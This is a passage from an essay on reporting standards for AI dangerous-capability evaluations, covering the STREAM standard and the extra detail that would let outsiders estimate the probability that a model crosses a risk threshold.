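The standard has six parts. A developer should explain which threat the test relates to and what score would be strong evidence for or against the capability. It should describe how the tasks were made and graded, and which version of the model it tested, with which safeguards and elicitation methods. It should report a typical score with its uncertainty and the number of runs, and compare the model with people or explain why it can't.

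The sixth part covers interpretation and is the most relevant to the errors above. Developers should state what results would have overturned their conclusion, how much they expect performance to improve with better elicitation, how long staff had to interpret the results, and whether those staff disagreed. STREAM didn't apply to Anthropic's survey, which wasn't a biology benchmark, but a report written to the same standard would have had to discuss the five people who first gave higher answers.

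STREAM doesn't ask for a crossing probability. A developer could meet all its requirements and still finish with "we believe the risk is low". For outsiders to calculate the probability themselves, a report would also have to include:

- The number of successes and attempts on each task, and which tasks share a template or piece of software. Where the tasks are secret, the developer can number them instead of describing them.
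- The meaning of every "±", and the error in any control group or human baseline.
- A range for the elicitation gap with a probability attached, based on how much earlier models improved after their first tests.
- A range for the cut-off, with the date on which the developer chose it and the reasons for choosing it.
- What the developer expected before the test, so that readers can use a different starting point.
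- Any reason to think that these errors are related, such as evaluators who underestimate attackers in general.
- Each expert's own probability where the decision rests on judgment, including first answers that the expert later changed.
- The probability at which the developer would have acted.
- The direction in which any redacted evidence moved the estimate, and roughly how far.

Most of this would not help an attacker or a competitor. The last item is the hardest, because a company may consider even the direction sensitive. In that case, an outside evaluator with full access could publish its own probabilities, calculated with and without the redacted evidence.
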